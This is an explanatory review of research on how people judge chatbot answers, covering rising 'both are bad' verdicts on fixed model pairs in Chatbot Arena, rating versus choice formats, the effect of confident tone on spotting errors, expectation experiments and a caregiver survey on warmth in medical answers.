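Complaints that a chatbot has got worse are hard to interpret because the product may have changed. Gizmodo's *Is ChatGPT Getting Worse?* reported in July 2023 that, in one comparison, the share of GPT-4's code that ran fell from 50% in March to 10% in June. Peter Welinder, a vice-president at OpenAI, denied that the company had made GPT-4 dumber and said that more people were coming to terms with its limits. According to Centrum.cz's *Google má problém*, over 60% of some 1,200 voters in a magazine's online poll thought Google's Gemini had got worse in recent months. Gemini's app can switch models automatically,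 so those voters may not have been judging the same model throughout.

Chen and colleagues therefore kept only votes between fixed versions of models. They included 33 dated versions that companies publish as unchanging, such as gpt-4-0314, and 73 models whose weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, are public and fixed. They excluded 23 model names that a company could reassign to a newer model. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models, cast between 1 May 2023 and 14 August 2024.

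Fixed versions are not enough if the mix of models changes. Suppose that in January all 1,000 votes go to one weak pair, and 200 of them (20%) are "both are bad". By June the weak pair gets only 100 votes, of which 30 are "both are bad", and a new, stronger pair gets 900, of which 162 are. The overall share has slipped to 19.2%, although people now reject the weak pair's answers 30% of the time. To avoid this problem, the researchers gave each pair its own starting level and estimated how verdicts changed within pairs:

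chance of "both are bad" = the pair's own level + β × months since May 2023

The pair's own level accounts for how good the two models are, and β is the average monthly change in how people judge the same two models.

### How a rising threshold changes a vote

In the researchers' model of a vote, visitors reject both answers only if the better one falls below their acceptance threshold. If two answers have quality 6 and 5 and the threshold is 5.5, the first is acceptable and gets the vote. If the threshold rises to 7, neither is acceptable and the visitor clicks "both are bad". The absolute verdict has changed, but the visitor would still say the first answer is better if asked.

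Each Arena vote is a single click, so when a visitor rejects both answers, the log doesn't show which one they preferred. Only decisive votes, where the visitor picked a winner, provide evidence about preferences, and a higher threshold affects which votes are decisive.

Suppose the stronger model wins 54 of 80 decisive votes, or 67.5%. The threshold then rises, and ten of those 80 voters click "both are bad" instead. If those ten votes had been split evenly between the models, the stronger model is left with 49 of 70, or 70%. Its share has risen although nobody's preference has changed. The share would stay flat if preferences stayed the same and the lost votes resembled the remaining ones, but it could also stay flat if two opposite changes offset each other.

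### Harsher verdicts on the same pairs

Within the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The average share was 17.1%. The estimated share was 6.5 points above its May 2023 level by December 2023, and 17.8 points above it by August 2024.

Few pairs stayed on the site long enough to show the whole rise. Visitors cast 92% of the votes in 2024, and half the votes were on pairs that people had judged for about two months or less. The estimate for the full fifteen months therefore links many overlapping pairs, like a price index that replaces products that shops stop selling. Among the few pairs judged for at least six months, mostly pairs of older models with public weights, the rise was a smaller 1.10 points a month.

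Fourteen pairs of models had at least 50 votes in both May to October 2023 and February to August 2024, so the two periods can be compared directly, without modelling the trend. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in all fourteen pairs, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. If rises and falls were equally likely and the pairs were independent, all fourteen would rise about once in 16,000 tries. The pairs share models and voters, so the true odds are less extreme, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

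The site's overall figures showed none of this. Voters chose "both are bad" in 19.4% of all votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, although the models had improved so much that an average model from the later month would be expected to score about 78% against one from the earlier month. The estimated drift of 17.8 points implies that voters with the standards of May 2023 would have rejected only about 3% of the answer pairs in August 2024. That figure is rough, since it assumes that the drift on older models applied equally to new ones, but it indicates how much improvement the harsher verdicts could have hidden.

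### Preferences between two answers

The extra rejections came from visitors who would earlier have picked a winner. The share of decisive votes fell by 1.62 percentage points a month, while the share of ties barely changed.

To see whether the winners had changed too, the researchers rated every model by its wins and losses and looked at pairs with clearly different ratings. The higher-rated model won 66.7% of the decisive votes. Its share showed no trend from January to August 2024 (0.00 points a month, with a 95% interval of −1.9 to 1.9 points for the total change), while the share of "Both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points.

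The stronger model's share of votes did not drift towards 50% in 2024, as it would have if voters had stopped distinguishing better answers from worse ones. *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?*, an article about the study in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, said that they had stopped.

The stronger model's share fell during 2023, at one point to 9.4 points below its May level. From December onwards it stayed 4.1 to 6.0 points below that level. Chen and colleagues note that there were few votes and few models at the time, but the 2023 data still include almost 59,000 decisive votes on these pairs. By their reasoning, a falling share could mean that voters were paying less attention or finding the answers harder to tell apart, or that the stronger models had got worse. The claim that preferences were stable while standards rose therefore applies only to 2024.

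A single rating may also be too simple to describe a model. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) finds that one score per model does not fully predict Arena votes, and gives one possible reason, that voters value different things. This effect changes the expected margin between two models, but the higher-rated one should usually still be stronger. Rankings are less stable near the top. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) examines how removing a small fraction of votes can reorder the leading models. The stable result in 2024 concerns pairs at least 20 rating points apart, so it is weak evidence about which of two near-equal models ranks higher.

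A drifting threshold can affect a ranking, depending on how the site counts rejections. Chen and colleagues count "both are bad" as half a win for each model. Suppose the stronger model consistently wins two-thirds of decisive votes, but decisive votes fall from 64% to 50% of the total because more people reject both answers. Its overall score drops from about 61% to 58%, and the implied gap between the models shrinks from 75 rating points to 58, even though voters' preferences haven't changed. To check that their conclusion did not depend on this choice, Chen and colleagues recalculated the ratings without ties or rejections, which made almost no difference. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) excludes "both are bad" votes from its analysis of Arena data. This avoids the distortion but discards the only votes that show whether voters found an answer good enough.

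### The same voters and new ones

The log gives each voter an identifier, and verdicts also became harsher within the same identifier. Among the 24,508 identifiers that appeared over at least a month, "both are bad" rose by 1.90 points a month. When the same identifier judged the same pair of models more than a month apart, it rose by 2.30 points a month, though this estimate uses fewer than 12,000 votes and is much less precise. If each identifier stands for one person, a change in who votes, such as sceptics replacing early enthusiasts, can't explain these rises.

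The site derives each voter identifier from the network address, so everyone in an office may share one, and a person who votes at home and at work may have two. If different people vote from the same address over time, some of the apparent change in a voter's behavior comes from one person replacing another. This could explain the whole rise only if the newcomers at each address were consistently harsher than the people they replaced.

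Later newcomers to the site were harsher than earlier ones. Counting only each identifier's first recorded vote, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.25 points for every month later that a voter arrived. A first vote on a given pair was 11.6 points more likely to be a rejection in August 2024 than in May 2023. Some of these newcomers were probably experienced users with a new address. But in the same month, people with at least ten earlier votes rejected both answers only 2.56 points more often than others, so a few experienced users among the newcomers could not account for most of the 11.6-point rise.

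Both groups therefore became harder to satisfy, and later newcomers were already harder to satisfy at their first recorded vote. They may have developed higher standards by using other AI products, or they may have been more demanding people to begin with. The first-vote data fit both explanations, and only the comparison of the same voters over time suggests that individuals changed.

### Harder prompts, altered models and page redesigns

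Even with the same voter and the same two models, verdicts can become harsher because people make harder requests, a company runs the model differently, or the website changes. The researchers repeated the analysis in 28 ways to test these explanations. The monthly rise ranged from 0.97 to 2.61 points and was statistically significant in all but one. The table gives some of the results.

| Votes compared | Monthly rise in "both are bad" (points) |
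|---|---|
| All pairs of fixed models | 1.71 |
| Adjusted for the prompt's language, content and difficulty | 1.63 |
| Easy English prompts without follow-up messages | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models only | 1.41 |
| Models with public weights only | 2.12 |
| Models with stable answer length only | 1.16 |
| Within periods between major changes to the page | 2.61 |
| Within periods between any changes to the page | 1.03 |

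The most serious rival explanation is that people's prompts became harder. People who discover that a model can write a short program may then ask for a whole game, and they will be disappointed more often without having raised their standards for any particular answer. The log has no prompt text, but the site's operators had used a language model to tag every prompt for seven features, such as complexity and the need for specialist knowledge. They did this afterwards and used the same written criteria throughout, so the tags should mean the same thing in 2023 as in 2024. Adjusting for the tags hardly changed the trend.

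But the tags may miss a lot. Together with the other facts recorded about prompts and conversations, they explained only 2% of the variation in votes on a given pair. The researchers calculated that if all prompt features together could explain at most 2.6% of the variation, unrecorded features would have to be linked to the trend 36 times as strongly as the recorded ones to explain it completely. If the maximum were 10%, they would have to be linked only 2.7 times as strongly. Nobody knows the right maximum. The most direct check used prompts that many people had sent and found a rise of 1.61 points a month, but there were too few votes for the result to be significant. Even those prompts varied, because the log didn't record which of them were the same.

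To check for changes in how companies ran the models, the researchers looked at answer length. A new instruction to be brief, for example, would shorten answers even if the model stayed the same. Only eight of the 40 models they checked had a stable length, and the rise on pairs of those models was 1.16 points a month. That is lower than the main estimate, so altered settings may have contributed, though these pairs also covered different models and months.

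Length is only a partial test. Idealogeek's *Pourquoi les anciennes IA semblent devenir moins bonnes après une nouvelle sortie*, an unsigned article on a French website, describes a decline in Claude that Anthropic attributed to technical faults. One was an instruction to write less, which a check on length would probably catch. Another was a bug that erased the model's earlier reasoning, which could make answers worse without making them shorter. To explain the Arena results, such faults would have to affect many companies' models, including those with public weights, at about the same rate.

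The site's code changed 56 times during the study, including eleven large changes. If a redesign had made the "both are bad" button easier to notice, rejections should have jumped on that date. The shifts at large changes averaged 1.6 points, the same as at comparison dates, and the only two significant shifts were downwards. Rejections also kept rising between redesigns.

### Adaptation-level theory

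Chen and colleagues favour an explanation from the psychologist Harry Helson's adaptation-level theory, in which people judge a thing against a reference point formed from similar things they have experienced. As those similar things get better, the reference point rises and the same thing seems worse.

Suppose, as a simplification, that a voter's reference point is the average quality of the answers she has read. After answers of quality 4, 5 and 6, her reference point is 5, and an answer of 5.5 seems better than usual. After she reads answers of 7 and 8 from new models, her reference point rises to 6, and an answer of 5.5 seems worse than usual. She would still prefer it to an answer of 5, because she can compare two answers on the screen without relying on a reference point from memory.

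The theory differs from another common account of satisfaction, in which people compare a product with what they expected of that product. Arena's voters did not know which models they were judging, so they could hardly have had expectations of each model. A reference point based on AI systems in general would also explain why newcomers were harsher from their first vote, if they had already used better models elsewhere.

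If a voter's reference point is an average of long experience, a single impressive answer should barely move it. For a voter who has read 50 answers with an average quality of 6, reading one of quality 9 raises the average only to 6.06. This is easy to test on Arena because the site, not the voter, chose which models appeared. Voters who had just seen a stronger model were no harsher on the next pair, and when each voter was compared only with themselves, they were very slightly milder.

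This result fits the theory but gives it little independent support, since it would look the same if exposure to better models had no effect. The long-term data are weak evidence for a similar reason. The average rating of models on Arena rose almost in a straight line (its correlation with the date was 0.99), so anything else that grew steadily between 2023 and 2024 would fit the harsher verdicts equally well. For instance, voters might have learned to recognise the models' typical mistakes. Sudden improvements would be more informative, but verdicts did not respond to them consistently. Rejections fell by 1.3 points when a new version of GPT-4 Turbo arrived in April 2024 and rose by 5.0 points when GPT-4o arrived in May.

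### Correcting verdicts with other frozen models

A company that tracks how often people reject its model's outputs needs to know how much of any rise in rejections comes from the model itself. If everyone has become harsher, the company should be able to estimate by how much from votes on other models that haven't changed. The research idea that each scientist scored twice served the same purpose, but a correction based on thousands of votes is far more precise than one based on two scores per person.

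The researchers tested this on 18 fixed models with at least 10,000 votes each over at least four months. For each model, they estimated the monthly changes in the rate of "both are bad" verdicts from pairs that did not include it, then subtracted those changes from the rate on the model's own pairs. Suppose that the rate on one model's pairs rises from 15% in January to 23% in June, while the rate on all the other fixed pairs rises by 7 points. The corrected June figure is 16%, so only one point of the rise is specific to the model.

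Before the correction, rejections rose by an average of 1.40 points a month, and the rise was significant for 17 of the 18 models. A company looking at the raw figures would have concluded that almost all the models were getting worse. After the correction, the average rise was 0.19 points. Three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall, and these might be real changes worth investigating.

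The success of the correction is good evidence that the drift was common to the models rather than caused by separate faults in each company's service. It does not show that a change in voters' standards caused the drift. If everybody had started to write harder prompts, rejections would also have risen on all the pairs, and the same subtraction would have removed that rise. Which of these caused the drift hardly matters to a company that only wants to know whether its own model has changed.

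The method also needs reference models that stay in use. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue that old comparisons stop representing current performance as sites retire models and prompts shift. Saved answers to fixed prompts would avoid both problems, because people could judge the same text in every period.

Developers should remove the drift if they want to know whether a customer-service model has deteriorated, but not if they want to know whether customers are satisfied. A customer who now expects an exact refund date is dissatisfied without one, even if people were happy with vague replies in 2023. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting both figures.

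### Criteria that the votes do not record

Voters who choose "both are bad" don't give a reason, so a higher threshold is only one possible explanation for the results. Voters would also reject more answers at the old threshold if they read more closely and noticed more flaws.

Criteria drift could have the same effect. Suppose the voter who saw answers of quality 6 and 5 starts to expect answers to cite sources, and gives this new criterion a weight of 0.2. If neither answer cites any, their scores fall to 4.8 and 4.0. Both are now below the old threshold of 5.5, but their order is the same. A stable ranking therefore rules out only changes in criteria that would have favoured one model over the other. Even these could have gone unnoticed, because the researchers pooled the pairs, and a change that helped the stronger model in some pairs could have hurt it in others.

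To make the results easier to interpret, the researchers suggest asking every voter which answer is better and, separately, whether each one is acceptable, so that voters can reject answers and still state a preference. They also suggest showing answers with known flaws. This could distinguish closer scrutiny from a higher threshold for acceptability, because more attentive voters would catch more of the flaws. To detect new criteria, the site would also have to ask voters what was wrong with the answers.

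### Arena after August 2024

The log ends just before a large change in the models. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, appeared in September 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The best score on Epoch's capabilities index has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

Arena voters have since rejected both answers less often. In a talk about the site's data, *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, Gostev (2026) looked at votes between the 25 strongest models. "Both are bad" made up about 17–20% of these votes before reasoning models appeared, about 12% after OpenAI released o1, and about 9% in the latest period. The share fell a lot for mathematics and less for creative writing.

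The 25 strongest models in 2026 are not the same ones as in 2024, so the fall does not show that voters became more lenient. The share would fall if standards kept rising but models improved faster, or if standards stopped rising. The fall does suggest that harsher verdicts no longer offset improvements in the models, as they had between May 2023 and August 2024, when the overall share ended close to where it began. The rise on fixed pairs had to slow eventually, because at the 2024 rate of 1.91 points a month, a pair that started at 20% would reach 100% in three and a half years.

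LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes a newer release of votes from 140,000 conversations between April and July 2025, with the full text of prompts and answers. The share of difficult prompts and coding tasks had grown substantially, which is a reason to take the prompt explanation seriously for later years, though the site had also changed the program that sorts prompts into categories. The same analysis estimated how much an answer's style affects which answer people choose, and found the effect fairly stable over time. This estimate is one of the few signs in Arena's data of how much a particular quality matters to voters, but it is an average and could hide opposite changes among them.

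Researchers can't simply extend the earlier study with the newer data. These data include the text that the old log lacked, but *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* notes that Arena's data do not identify the voter, so researchers can't compare votes by the same person. Since May 2025, visitors have been able to continue a conversation after voting, and Arena passes the winning answer on to the next two models. About 30% of votes in the new format come after the first vote in a conversation. Researchers could still repeat the comparison within fixed pairs, using only first votes, to check whether people have gone on rejecting the same models more often.

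## Experiments on question format, tone and expectations

Arena's log could not show why voters became harsher. In an experiment, researchers can change one thing at a time, such as the form of the question, the tone of the answer or what people have heard about the model. They either keep the substance of the answers fixed or measure it separately.

### Ratings and choices that disagree

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared two common ways of asking people to judge model answers. Thirteen online workers rated single answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model, from 1 to 7. Thirteen others saw the same answers in pairs and chose the better one or called them equal. Both groups were told to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness along with their own judgement.

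The researchers then converted the ratings into choices, so that an answer rated 5 beat one rated 4 and two answers rated 5 tied. The converted ratings and the direct choices disagreed in 59.4% of 500 pairs. In 45% of all pairs, one method produced a winner and the other a tie, and in 14.2% they picked opposite winners.

The mismatches with a tie probably come more from the scale than from the raters' criteria. Raters gave many answers a 7, and two answers with a 7 count as equal even if the rater prefers one. The scale doesn't explain the mismatches with opposite winners, but one pair of answers suggests a possible cause.

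The task was to write a question of 15 to 30 words that contained a blank, used the word "peeling", and named PersonX and PersonY once each. PersonX had to be the only sensible answer. Neither of the two responses contained a blank. The first asked which person was better at peeling oranges and added that PersonX should count as the expert. The second told a long story about an orange, asked who was peeling it, and gave the answer.

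Three raters gave the first answer 4, 4 and 5, while the second got 2, 1 and 2 because it broke so many of the rules. But two of the three people who saw both answers preferred the second. One thought it made more sense, and the other thought it worked as a riddle while the first was boring. The raters had compared each answer with the instructions, whereas these two people were choosing between two failures and picked the one they enjoyed more. Both groups could be sincere, because they weighted following the rules and being a good riddle differently.

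It is less clear that the format caused the difference in weights. The paper's abstract describes the opposite pattern, with raters favouring denser answers and choosers favouring accurate ones. The raters and choosers were also different people, who might have disagreed in any format.

Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices with the majority of three others, counting half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. The ratings and choices matched on 40.6% of pairs, and only one of them was a tie on another 45%, so the same scoring gives about 63% agreement. Changing the format therefore produced about as much disagreement as changing the person. The comparison is rough because the ratings and choices each pooled three people's answers, which should have made them agree more. Inconsistency also contributes, since people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*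 matched their own earlier choices only 68% of the time.

Bansal and colleagues also compared ratings of answers shown side by side with ratings of the same answers shown alone. The ranking of the two answers differed between the formats in 58% of pairs, although the scale was the same. This fits Hsee's finding that people rely on different attributes when they see options alone than when they see them together, but inconsistent rating could produce a similar figure.

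The format can even affect which model looks better. The researchers trained one program on ratings and another on choices, and had each pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca. When people judged by choosing, the answers picked by the program trained on choices beat a reference model's 45.1% of the time, against 39.2% for those picked by the program trained on ratings. When people judged by rating, the program trained on ratings did slightly better.

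### Newer comparisons of scores and choices

Alpaca was a weak model, so its answers often failed in obvious ways. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with 30 legal tasks and outputs from Claude Opus 4.6. They varied the prompts to get work at three levels of quality. Practising attorneys from a single pool scored outputs against rubrics written by legal experts, and also compared outputs in pairs.

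The attorneys' choices ranked the three levels in almost the intended order, with an average rank correlation of 0.908, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation for the rubric scores was only 0.150. Individual judgements were much less reliable than the ranking from the pooled choices. The attorneys chose the output from the better prompt 66.9% of the time, and it scored higher in 54.2% of rubric comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Pooling many choices must have cancelled out much of the inconsistency.

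However, the experiment changed more than the answer scale. A rubric fixes the criteria in advance, while someone choosing between two briefs can use any quality they notice. The rubrics may have left out things that attorneys value, or the attorneys may have applied them inconsistently. People choosing between briefs could also have responded to a surface feature, such as length, that happened to differ between the three prompts. The result shows that the two procedures measure different things, but not that anyone's criteria changed.

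*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which collected experts' aesthetic judgements, shows more clearly how differently people use a scale. On a scale from 1 to 5, individual experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One expert gave a 1 or a 5 only 10% of the time, and another did so 81% of the time. Yet the order implied by each expert's ratings correlated with the group's order at 0.714 or higher. The experts largely agreed about what was better, even when their scores suggested that they disagreed about how good everything was. When they chose between pairs, the lowest correlation rose to 0.777.

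LLM judges can be less reliable when they choose between answers than when they score each one separately. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested answers with irrelevant features that the judge tended to favour in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* These features reversed about 35% of the judge's choices but only 9% of its absolute scores.

### Confident answers and missed errors

Tone can affect a judgement even when people know which criterion to apply. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked online workers whether answers contained factual errors. The researchers had generated the answers with hidden instructions that changed the tone by telling the model to sound cautious and uncertain, to sound authoritative, to use simple language, or to use complex language.

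These instructions could also change the content, so the researchers checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The table shows the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

| Hidden instruction | Online workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
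| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The workers reported the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, although the researchers found nearly the most errors there. The gap between the workers' and researchers' counts was much smaller for uncertain answers. Complexity had no significant effect on the errors workers reported, although they overlooked more repetition in complex answers.

The researchers' figures have limits. A sample of 300 gives about 60 answers per row, so each rate depends on roughly 6 to 15 answers with errors. The researchers also knew what they were testing. Uncertain answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong, which may be why they found fewer errors in them.

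Even so, the experiment gives good evidence that people's perception changed without their criteria changing. Everyone had the same definition of a factual error, but confident wording made errors harder to notice or easier to excuse.

This matters for researchers who use people's overall ratings to infer how much they care about each criterion. In another part of the study, Hosking and colleagues used regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered an answer's overall score. Refusals lowered it most, and factual errors had much less effect. People can't mark an answer down for an error they haven't noticed, so this result doesn't necessarily show that they care little about accuracy. For example, a manager who wants to reject every reply with a wrong refund date would seem not to care about dates if she approved replies that sounded so confident that she didn't check them.

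Overall quality scores also rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68). Confidence is one of people's criteria only if they like a confident style for its own sake. They may instead take it as a sign of accuracy, or better answers may sound more confident.

### Hedges in newer experiments

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) later varied tone more precisely. It randomly gave each explanation a hedged, neutral or confident tone, regardless of any errors in the reasoning, by swapping words such as "may" for "definitely". It also checked that these changes did not affect features such as length. This design avoids the problem that uncertain answers made fewer claims.

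*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested whether hedges help people notice errors. When hedges appeared only on the AI system's 36 wrong turns, people accepted 34% of those turns, compared with 59% without hedges. They also judged these wrong turns less likely to be correct. Acceptance of correct turns barely changed.

The researchers then let the system decide where to hedge, and 69% of its hedges fell on errors. People accepted 49% of the correct turns that it wrongly hedged, compared with 87% without the hedge, and accepted slightly more of the errors that it failed to hedge. None of the differences in this version was statistically significant. If the pattern is real, people treat tone as information about accuracy. Trusting confident answers may be a reasonable rule, but it fails for a model whose tone is a poor guide to its accuracy.

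Judges may have many chances to make this mistake with current models. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that people giving advice to quiz-takers used hedging words about 40% more often than language models did. The paper suggests that quiz-takers may have trusted the models partly for their confident style, though it did not vary the style to test this.

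Using an LLM judge doesn't remove the problem. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), seven language models scored hedged and confident answers to the same job-interview questions. All seven scored the confident answers higher on average, by 0.41 to 1.30 points. Tone may not explain the whole difference, because the paired answers sometimes differed in content. For example, one confident answer about the speed of algorithms added that the idea helps engineers evaluate performance.

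### An experiment on expectations

People often hear about a model before they use it, from an advertisement, a leaderboard or a colleague. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, July 2026) reported an experiment on how the expectations this creates affect ratings. The researchers recruited 162 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person worked with one of six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-5, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku or Claude Sonnet 4.

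Participants first read a page about a model from the same family, with its name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. For 54 people, the page described the model they were about to use. Another 54 read about a stronger model (oversold), and the remaining 54 about a weaker one (undersold). For example, an oversold participant might read about GPT-5 and then work with GPT-3.5.

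Everyone did the same three tasks in the same order. They tried to recreate a picture, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and made up funny phrases from sets of initials. Before and after the session, they rated the model's usefulness and ease of use from 1 to 5 and its intelligence from 1 to 7. Before and after each task, they rated how capable they felt of doing it with the model, and afterward they also reported whether the model had met their expectations. GPT-5 scored the finished work against a rubric.

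Before anyone had used a model, the average intelligence rating was 5.46 in the oversold group, 5.33 in the accurately informed group and 4.79 in the undersold group. As people used the models, the oversold group's ratings fell and the undersold group's rose, but Morabito and colleagues report that the gap did not fully close. The oversold group was using weaker models on average, because the strongest model in a family could not be described as a stronger one. If people had rated only what they used, the oversold group should have ended with lower ratings than the undersold group.

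The description had no detectable effect on the quality of the finished work, but stronger models led to better work. The researchers then looked at what predicted the change in each person's ratings. Each number in the table is the change in a rating, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in the predictor.

| Predictor | Change in usefulness and ease of use | Change in intelligence |
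|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Gain in how capable people felt | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| How far the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |

Ratings rose among people who felt more capable and among those whose expectations the model had met or exceeded. Neither figure for the quality of the work was statistically significant.

### What the expectation experiment leaves open

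The weak link with performance could partly reflect how hard the work was to score, since noisy scores make any real link look weaker. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of only 0.301 with people's scores, and people agreed no better with one another (0.298). With 162 participants, the result is also compatible with a true correlation of about 0.25 between performance and the change in the intelligence rating. Participants may also have judged their phrases by a different sense of humour from the one in GPT-5's rubric. Ratings did not follow GPT-5's measure of quality, but this does not show that people ignored quality.

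The researchers assigned the descriptions at random, but they could not assign feelings of competence or met expectations. Someone who liked a model for another reason might have said that it exceeded their expectations. The factors with strong figures in the table were therefore associated with better ratings but did not necessarily cause them.

One sentence in the paper's account of the procedure puts the first survey before the page that described the model. In that order, the description could not have caused the first difference in ratings. The sentence is probably a mistake, because the rest of the paper treats the survey as coming after the page, and such a large difference in the intelligence ratings would be very unlikely by chance (P = 0.0009).

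Expectations seem to have had two opposite effects. People who expected an intelligent model continued to see it as more intelligent, which is an effect on perception. But ratings also fell more when a model did not live up to its description, which is consistent with the description having raised people's threshold for acceptance. Both effects could occur without a change in people's criteria, though the surveys did not ask which qualities people valued.

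The groups also talked to the model differently. In the phrase-writing task, oversold participants sent more messages, but shorter ones, and their final phrases were closer to the model's own wording. Undersold participants sent longer messages and did more of the creative work with the model. Some of the difference in ratings may come from these conversations. These differences were largest in the last and most open-ended task, so either the task or the time spent could have increased them.

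Morabito and colleagues think that expectations also affect the votes behind public leaderboards. Their experiment is better evidence about customer surveys and ratings of named products, because a description could influence votes on Arena only if voters recognised a model by its style. Names can influence LLM judges too. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), judges scored another model's output 8 to 10 percentage points higher for informativeness when a false label presented it as their own.

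### Whether better instructions would help

Someone could reply that all these effects are measurement errors. On this view, people have settled criteria, and clearer instructions would help them apply those criteria regardless of format, tone or advertising.

The reply is most convincing for factual errors, because a claim is right or wrong whatever its tone. But Hosking and colleagues had already told the workers to check facts with Google or Wikipedia, and in ordinary answers they still reported errors at about a fifth of the researchers' rate. The workers earned £0.60 per pair of answers, typically over £13 an hour, which implies they spent less than three minutes checking each pair for seven kinds of error. Extra time might have helped them more than clearer wording. The researchers recommend using trained workers with an incentive to be accurate, but they did not test whether such workers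 would resist a confident tone.

Instructions can change verdicts. People who had checked an answer for a list of errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely than did the scores of people who had not seen the list. The list may have helped them notice errors or persuaded them that errors should count for more. Some of the difference would have appeared anyway, because in the first group the same person reported the errors and gave the score.

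Other effects have remedies that don't depend on instructions. If one expert's average score is 2.30 and another's is 3.65, a developer can compare each score with the average of the expert who gave it. Morabito and colleagues suggest hiding the model's name, or measuring people's expectations and allowing for them in the analysis.

The most direct evidence on training comes from *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), in which people chose which of two short clips from a driving game they preferred. A clip can be judged by the points the driver collected or by how close the driver's moves came to the best ones available. A driver can score well in a clip by picking up coins while heading the wrong way, so the two criteria sometimes favour different clips.

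People trained to use either criterion followed it closely. When they had to apply it to a new game, however, those trained on one criterion stopped following it, perhaps because the task had become too tiring. Changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect for some criteria in some settings. How far this applies to text is uncertain. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an overview of how developers train models on human judgements, notes that the effect of small interface changes on people's behaviour is not well studied.

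Training made people's choices more predictable, but the researchers decided which criterion people should use. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they want to change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. Greater agreement after training therefore doesn't show that people have become better at expressing what they want. In the example of the two riddles about peeling an orange, both raters and choosers would probably favour the first answer if told to count broken rules, and both could favour the second if told to pick the better riddle. Either instruction would remove the disagreement, but someone would first have to decide what the riddle was for.

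## Surveys and product changes: empathy against efficiency

How warm people want an answer to be also depends on what the answer is for. A parent who asks whether a feverish child needs a doctor may resent a paragraph of sympathy, but welcome it the next day when the fever has gone. Surveys and the history of changes to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, show that people disagree about warmth, length and speed. It is much less clear whether the same person wants different things at different times or people simply differ from one another.

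### Caregivers and answers about sick children

Huang, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*, surveyed 191 main caregivers of children in the United States. The team compiled 40 questions about common childhood infections, such as flu and ear infections, and medical experts vetted them. GPT-4o answered each question in four styles: brief, formal, evidence-based and empathetic. Each caregiver saw two answers to each of three random questions, for a total of 1,146 evaluations. They scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities and on overall satisfaction, and said what they liked and disliked.

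Before they saw any answers, the caregivers had rated how important each quality was. They could put no more than three qualities at each level, so they couldn't call everything very important. The researchers then used odds ratios to estimate how strongly each quality's score predicted overall satisfaction. With the other seven scores held constant, each extra point for warmth went with 1.48 times the odds of a higher overall rating (the chance of a higher rating divided by the chance of not getting one). If a caregiver had a 50% chance of giving the top rating, one more point for warmth would go with a chance of about 60%, and one more point for usefulness with about 72%.

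The last column of the table shows how much people agreed when scoring the same answer. A value of 1 means they all gave the same score, 0 means their scores were spread evenly over the scale, and −1 means their scores were split between the two extremes.

| Quality | Importance before seeing answers | Odds ratio for satisfaction | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Middle | 2.53 | 0.55 |
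| Thoroughness | Middle | 2.15 | 0.47 |
| Accuracy | High | 1.81 | 0.64 |
| Readability and style | Low | 1.75 | 0.48 |
| Credibility | High | 1.52 | 0.50 |
| Empathy and warmth | Lowest | 1.48 | 0.38 |
| Clarity | Middle | 1.45 | 0.53 |
| Comprehensiveness | Middle | 1.05 (not significant) | 0.55 |

Over 80% of caregivers rated credibility in the top two levels of importance, and nearly half rated warmth in the bottom two. Yet credibility and warmth predicted satisfaction about equally well.

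The caregivers may have misjudged their own criteria, but they could also have treated accuracy and credibility as minimum requirements. A parent might reject any answer that looks wrong, then choose the most useful and readable of the rest. Most of GPT-4o's answers seemed accurate to the caregivers, so this requirement would rarely have affected their ratings. Caregivers also scored each quality at the same time as their overall satisfaction, so a good overall impression could have raised all the scores, as it did when students in Nisbett and Wilson's study rated a teacher's accent.

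Caregivers rated how satisfied they were with each quality of an answer, not how much of it the answer contained, so the odds ratio for warmth does not mean that adding sympathy makes people more satisfied. Someone who dislikes sympathy from a machine would give a gushing answer low scores for both warmth and overall satisfaction, while someone who likes it would give high scores for both. Both responses raise the odds ratio, although the two people want opposite things.

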